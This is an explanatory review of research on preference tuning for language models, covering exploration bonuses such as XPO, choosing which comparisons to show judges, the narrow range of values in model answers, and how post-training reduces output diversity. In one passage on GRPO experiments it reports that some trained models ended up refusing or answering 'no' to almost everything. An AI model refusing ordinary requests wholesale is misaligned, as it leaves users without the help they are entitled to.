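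Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers only the response that the reward model ranks highest. If the best response is always ahead of the rest by a clear margin, the total loss from picking the top-ranked response stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. This helps explain why simple methods often work well. But "best" here means best among the responses the reference model can give, and when that response is rare, the limit can be so large that a learner could lose half a point per round for 100,000 rounds without exceeding it.

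### Exploration bonuses

Xie and colleagues' remedy, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), changes one line of online DPO. In each round, a judge compares a response from the current model with one from the reference model. XPO then adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i)$$

Here the $\tilde y_i$ are the responses drawn from the reference model so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimizing this term makes the reference model's typical responses less likely and, because probabilities must add up to 1, makes other responses more likely. The DPO loss counteracts this change wherever comparisons have already shown the typical response to be better. This is an old idea in reinforcement learning called optimism in the face of uncertainty. An agent assumes untested options are good, so it tries them and finds out whether they are.

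In the example with two answers, the first comparison of $b$ with $b$ still leaves the DPO loss tied, but the bonus breaks the tie in favor of the policy that makes $b$ less likely. That is the optimal policy, so XPO gives the better answer in the second round.

Xie and colleagues proved that XPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/T}$ over $T$ rounds, apart from other factors. $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible mix of responses would cover all the candidate policies, and it does not depend on the reference model. With two answers, it is at most 2, because an even mix covers both. The guarantee requires training to find the exact minimum of a loss that may have many local minima. The bound also includes a factor of $e^{2R}$ for rewards that range up to $R$.

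The experiments give weaker support. After three rounds of training with a preference model as the judge, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and online-style DPO scored 27.3. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and online-style DPO scored 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift such results by 3 or 4 points. They also set $\beta$ to 0.1, which is outside the range their proposition covers, drew both responses from the current model instead of drawing one from the reference model, and turned the bonus off in the third round.

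A common theoretical exploration bonus trains the reward model to raise the highest value that any policy could reach after subtracting the penalty. Li and colleagues proved that under a KL penalty this bonus doesn't change the resulting policies. Adding the same amount to every score increases the bonus without changing the reward model's predicted preferences or the best policy. With several other penalties, the bonus discourages exploration because it favors the responses that the reference model already gives most often. XPO's practical form avoids this problem because it acts directly on the probabilities of the reference model's responses.

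Li and colleagues designed a family of bonuses that provably push toward rare responses. On ordinary prompts, the improvement was small. With Llama-3-8B, models trained with the three versions of the bonus won 74.3% to 75.0% of comparisons with the starting model, against 73.1% for DPO and 72.4% for XPO. The variety of word sequences also changed little. For three-word sequences, the diversity score was 0.635 with DPO and between 0.632 and 0.640 with the new bonuses.

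The bonuses made a clearer difference where good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 math problems and removed the 5,000 that their reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest and counted how many test problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | DPO | With a bonus (three versions) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
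| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |

We would expect this pattern if exploration matters mainly when the reference model covers the right answers poorly. Counting success over 16 attempts also tests coverage better than judging a single answer, because the model gets credit for solutions it finds only occasionally.

### Which comparison teaches the most?

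A bonus can lead the model to unusual responses and still produce comparisons that tell us little about which response is best. Li and Yan give an example in which the reference model nearly always produces a worthless response and rarely produces either of two good ones. Suppose the three are worth 0, 8 and 10 points. If every comparison sets a new response against one from the reference model, as in XPO, the 8-point response wins 99.97% of the time and the 10-point response 99.995%. A judge would have to answer thousands of queries to reveal the difference between the two good responses, whereas a direct comparison would favor the better one 88% of the time.

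Li and Yan proved that in such a case, methods of this type can remain measurably worse than the best policy for up to about 11,000 rounds, with a probability of at least 1 in 64. Comparison with a reference policy helped Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expose behavior that was worse than the reference policy's. Once the model is much better than its reference, the same comparison reveals very little.

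Their alternative compares the current policy with the previous one and gives the bonus to responses whose advantage over the current policy is uncertain. They proved a regret bound for this method that has no exponential factors, but the bound contains the square of the number of possible answers. That number is manageable when there are three answers, but far too large when the answers are text.

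Zhang and colleagues base the bonus on what past comparisons lack. They turn each response into a list of 512 numbers computed from the language model's internal activity, and describe a pair by the difference $\psi$ between its two lists. The bonus for a new pair is larger when

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$$

is larger, where the matrix $V$ adds up the directions of all earlier pairs, starting from a small constant. Imagine only two directions, say length and tone, and a constant of 1. After 99 comparisons of answers that differ by one unit in length and not at all in tone, the uncertainty is 0.1 for another difference in length and 1 for a difference in tone. The model then has ten times as much uncertainty to gain from by varying its tone.

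After three rounds, this method scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. It solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty programming problems, compared with 15.2% for XPO and 14.5% for DPO. In a separate test, drawing both responses from the current model worked better than pairing responses from the previous model and the reference, which fits Li and Yan's argument.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how widely the collected comparisons spread. The ten most common directions accounted for 69% of the variation with DPO, 62% with XPO and 59% with their own method. They report that the effective share of all directions in use was 73%, 75% and 81%, respectively. By their definitions, these figures cannot all be correct, because if ten directions account for 69% of the variation, the effective number of directions is at most 21, or about 4% of the 512 total. The ranking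 of the methods may still be right, but the numbers do not show how much of the space the comparisons covered.

### Matching 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000

Earlier work on language models reported that exploration cut the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to five. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a factor of more than ten. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, its method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The paper also projects a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons, but this estimate extends the fitted curves far beyond the data.

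The experiments used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. In the offline baseline, the starting model writes all the responses before any training. The new method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the current model writes 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict the outcome of every possible pair. The judge receives the pair on which the predictions vary most. For instance, when one prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, the method favored the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

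Unlike XPO, which rewards the language model for producing unusual responses, this method only picks from what the model has already written, so it has the same limit as the selectors for robot clips. If 1.3% of a model's answers are of type C, there is a 19% chance that 16 responses include one. At 0.03%, the chance is about 0.5%. Sampling also rules out some answers, because at each step the model may choose only among its five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). A response that needs a less likely token at any point cannot appear, however highly the reward model would score it.

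The choices between these responses came from a simulator rather than from people. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It was also used for grading, where it compared one answer from the trained model with one from the starting model on each of 1,000 new prompts. Both models generated their answers by always taking the most likely next token.

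This measure is the simulator's rating of a model's most likely answer, and by that standard the saving is impressive. But it cannot show that a kind of answer is missing. The test uses one response per prompt, so a model that can produce only one kind of good answer gets the same score as a model that can produce several. If neither model ever produces a better kind of answer, no comparison in the test includes it. And if the simulator underrates some kind of answer because the people who provided its training data seldom saw it, a model that learns to avoid that kind of answer will score higher.

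## Which answers do language model comparisons leave out?

To find out whether people want a kind of answer that language models rarely give, researchers have to offer it and see whether anyone picks it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this with 15,000 people in five countries, then checked how often 21 language models gave the same kinds of answers on their own.

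One example is a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others would prefer a secular one, but a model may offer only secular replies.

### What people chose and what models wrote

The study places answers on two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, an international survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, such as reason, individual choice and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust, to self-expression values, which include diversity, environmental protection and a say in political decisions.

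The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The study used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast. For 70% of them, the answers varied along one of the two scales. Each participant saw 20 prompts with four answers each, all written by the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was the model's default answer. The researchers selected and labeled the other three, two from opposite ends of a scale and one balanced. Choosing a traditional or survival answer scored 0, a balanced one ½, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. Averaging these scores gave each participant a position on both scales.

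The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and GPT-4o scored every answer by comparing it with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends, while people's scores varied in every direction. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

This figure is easy to misread because the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer. Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with the other three countries in between. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave that end of the scale two of the four answers. Putting them back moved people's scores toward self-expression, but a significant share of people still scored on the survival side,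 and scores on the traditional scale remained balanced. The other 59% therefore did not necessarily dislike what models write, since many of them may often have picked the default.

Some of the variation among people is also noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two scales. Without the default choices, the average American had only five or six choices left, about three per scale. Someone with no leaning who picked three answers at random would score off center 74% of the time. Each model's score averages many more answers, so it varies less.

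Judges usually choose among at most four answers, so Zhang and colleagues checked how often a set of four from one model contained at least one answer of a given kind. Averaged over the models, 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. This is the finding that matters most for preference training, and it doesn't depend on people's scores. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own 80% to 84% of the time on the traditional scale and 88% to 91% on the survival scale.

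Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, did not reliably add variety, and it changed the wording more than the values. Switching to Hindi had a clearer effect on some models, which gave more answers expressing traditional and survival values. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity when it introduced Wikipedia in English, but stressed free access and saving time in Hindi. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that sampling across languages broadens the values and cultural knowledge in a model's answers. Comparisons written only in English therefore leave out some answers that the same models would give in another language.

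Other evidence of narrow answers lacks a human baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original study's models. The river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, and many rarer images made up the rest. The answers were narrow, but the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might have been nearly as repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

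### Asking for four answers at once

The models could write traditional answers but seldom did by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked for four answers in a single reply and said they should "represent diverse values". The instruction didn't name any values, yet 60% of the sets of four contained a traditional answer and 53% a survival answer. Errors by the AI judge are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

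When a model writes four answers independently, it starts from the same probabilities each time, so its most common approach tends to recur. If every prompt had the same chance of a traditional answer, a rate of 15% for sets of four would mean about 4% per answer, and reaching 60% would take 23 independent answers. In a joint reply, the earlier answers are part of the text the model continues. Those answers and the request for diversity make the model less likely to repeat an approach. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling.

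*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) documents a similar gap between the distributions models can describe and the answers they produce across separate runs. In one example, a model answered with the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, which was far from the distribution it was supposed to follow.

Zhang and colleagues compare independent and joint answers to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent answers all began with "Of course!" and included a similarly worded question about what was going on. Its joint answers included a friendly chat, a suggestion to try working for just five minutes, and a defense of slowing down. But all four of Qwen2.5-72B's joint answers agreed to chat and none urged the user to start working first, so a joint set can still leave out an obvious alternative.

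The instruction asks for both several answers and diverse values, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different prompt, which asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique*, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The probabilities may not be essential, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this prompt with a plain request for all possible answers on a set of simple questions. With up to 50 answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 90% of the possibilities with probabilities and 89% without, while GPT-4o covered 84% with them and 90% without.

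Rewording a request for a single answer seems to have less effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of different ideas did not change significantly.

The coverage figures also measure variety only along two scales that the researchers chose in advance. They tested this choice in a pilot study with about 200 people per country, who could rate existing answers and write their own preferred ones. The two scales stood out among the four considered. But each person responded to only 14 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other values. They found that ordinary sampling fails even on these two very broad scales. They consider their positive result weaker, because the success of joint answers on these scales does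 not prove that such answers would reveal other kinds of preference.

### What training learns from each set of answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the missing answers affect what a model learns. They used prompts from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people discussed mostly value-laden topics with language models and judged the answers. They considered it the most diverse open dataset of its kind. For each prompt, they compared three sources of candidate answers: Llama-3.3-70B's independent answers, its joint answers, and PRISM's original answers from 21 models.

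GPT-4o then simulated a judge who always prefers one of the four values. Zhang and colleagues used its choices to train two Llama models with four methods. The methods were putting ten preferred answers in the prompt as examples, fine-tuning on preferred answers, fine-tuning followed by DPO, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o then compared the trained models with the originals on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means training had no overall effect on the chosen value.

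The table shows the win rates of the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO.

| Value the judge prefers | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Joint answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The larger 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 50% to 62% for independent answers and 64% to 87% for joint ones. Using 21 models instead of one added much less than asking a single model for four answers at once.

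To learn that a judge prefers secular answers, a model needs comparisons in which a secular answer beats a less secular one. When all the candidates are equally secular, the judge rates them as tied, and the training program picks a winner arbitrarily. This explains why joint answers made it easier to learn secular-rational values, which the models already favored.

Joint answers did not help in every case. When the smaller model received ten examples of survival answers in its prompt, its win rate was 43% with joint answers and 49% with PRISM's, so the joint examples made it worse than the original model. The GRPO results are harder to interpret because the penalty for straying from the original model varied. With ordinary candidates, some models ended up refusing or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers raised that penalty, in one case to eight times the value used with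 joint answers. The higher penalty may itself have lowered the win rates. The DPO runs in the table all used the same penalty, so they are a fairer comparison.

On PRISM answers, GPT-4o agreed with human labels 86% of the time on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale. Its errors matter less here than in the survey, because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results. The experiment tested whether a model could learn GPT-4o's preferences, even if GPT-4o sometimes rated the values incorrectly. But this judge was a program, and none of the four methods trained a separate reward model on its choices. DPO has only an implied reward, and GRPO got its scores directly from GPT-4o.

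In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) classified the stances of answers on topics such as immigration and abortion in two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Here too, preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Small Llama and Qwen models trained on these datasets mostly kept the stances they had after supervised fine-tuning, although one training method raised support for climate action by 27 percentage points.

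A later experiment used 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting answer always won, DPO raised a Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, which includes a KL penalty, barely changed it. Contrasting answers are therefore not enough to shift a model's position if the training method holds the model close to its starting point.

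*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for looking for such gaps in existing data. The method finds interpretable features in a dataset's answers and separates the preferences the dataset can measure from those people express in it.

Zhang and colleagues used joint generation to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of a conversation, people chose among three joint answers and one default answer, and in later turns among four joint answers. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can study how people disagree. But participants needed some English, and older and less educated people were hard to recruit. All the candidate answers came from Llama-3.3-70B,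 so the dataset lacks any answer that this model doesn't give even when asked for variety.

### How tuning narrows the next round

These gaps come from the models' default behavior, not from a hand-written reward, so they support the comparison with robots only by analogy. But a model's defaults depend partly on its earlier tuning. If developers take the next candidate answers from a tuned model, one round of training can limit which answers people see in the next.

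In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this effect in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo's Think version learned from the step-by-step reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct version learned from more varied sources. The RL-Zero version was trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, without fine-tuning or DPO first. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

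| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed almost a quarter of the original diversity in the Instruct version. It removed little in the Think version, probably because fine-tuning had already removed most of that model's diversity. Much of the narrowing can therefore happen before anyone compares two answers. Further fine-tuning can also partly reverse it. Fine-tuning for the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some of the lost diversity, probably because the data was broader.

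On average, 16 answers from the original model contained about as much variety as 3.4 completely different answers. After all the training stages, this fell to about 1.8. Word choice stayed as varied or became more varied, so a judge could receive several answers that look different but mean nearly the same thing. On prompts from PRISM, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity. But in a separate test, its answers to these prompts still often contradicted one another, so they may not all have taken the same position.

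Losing diversity isn't always bad. Part of the loss on math and programming tasks came from eliminating wrong answers. In creative writing, both tuned versions lost 63% of their diversity, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a trained model cannot fix the problem by itself, but the only such change they tested in depth was turning off the Think version's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' results with joint answers suggest that a prompt can bring back at least some missing answers without retraining.

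*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models start out more varied than the text they should imitate and others less varied, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring both closer to that text's level of diversity. But it notes that preference tuning tends to reduce diversity.

*Verbalized Sampling* attributes much of this reduction to the judges, who tend to prefer familiar text. A reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would still push a language model toward conventional answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) instead attributes the reduction to the KL penalty, which strongly favors the majority's choice when groups disagree.

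For example, suppose a reference model gives answers X and Y equally often, and 60% of people prefer X. The reward model correctly learns these odds of 1.5 to 1 for X. With a penalty weight of $\beta=0.1$, training raises the odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives X 98% of the time. If the next round draws two answers at random from the tuned model, only about 3% of the pairs contain both X and Y, compared with 50% before. The 40% of people who prefer Y have few chances to choose it.

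*Diverse Preference Learning* proposes splitting the penalty into two parts, so that a developer can control how varied the answers are separately from how close they stay to the reference model. The split made chat answers more diverse and helped models solve difficult math problems when they had several attempts.
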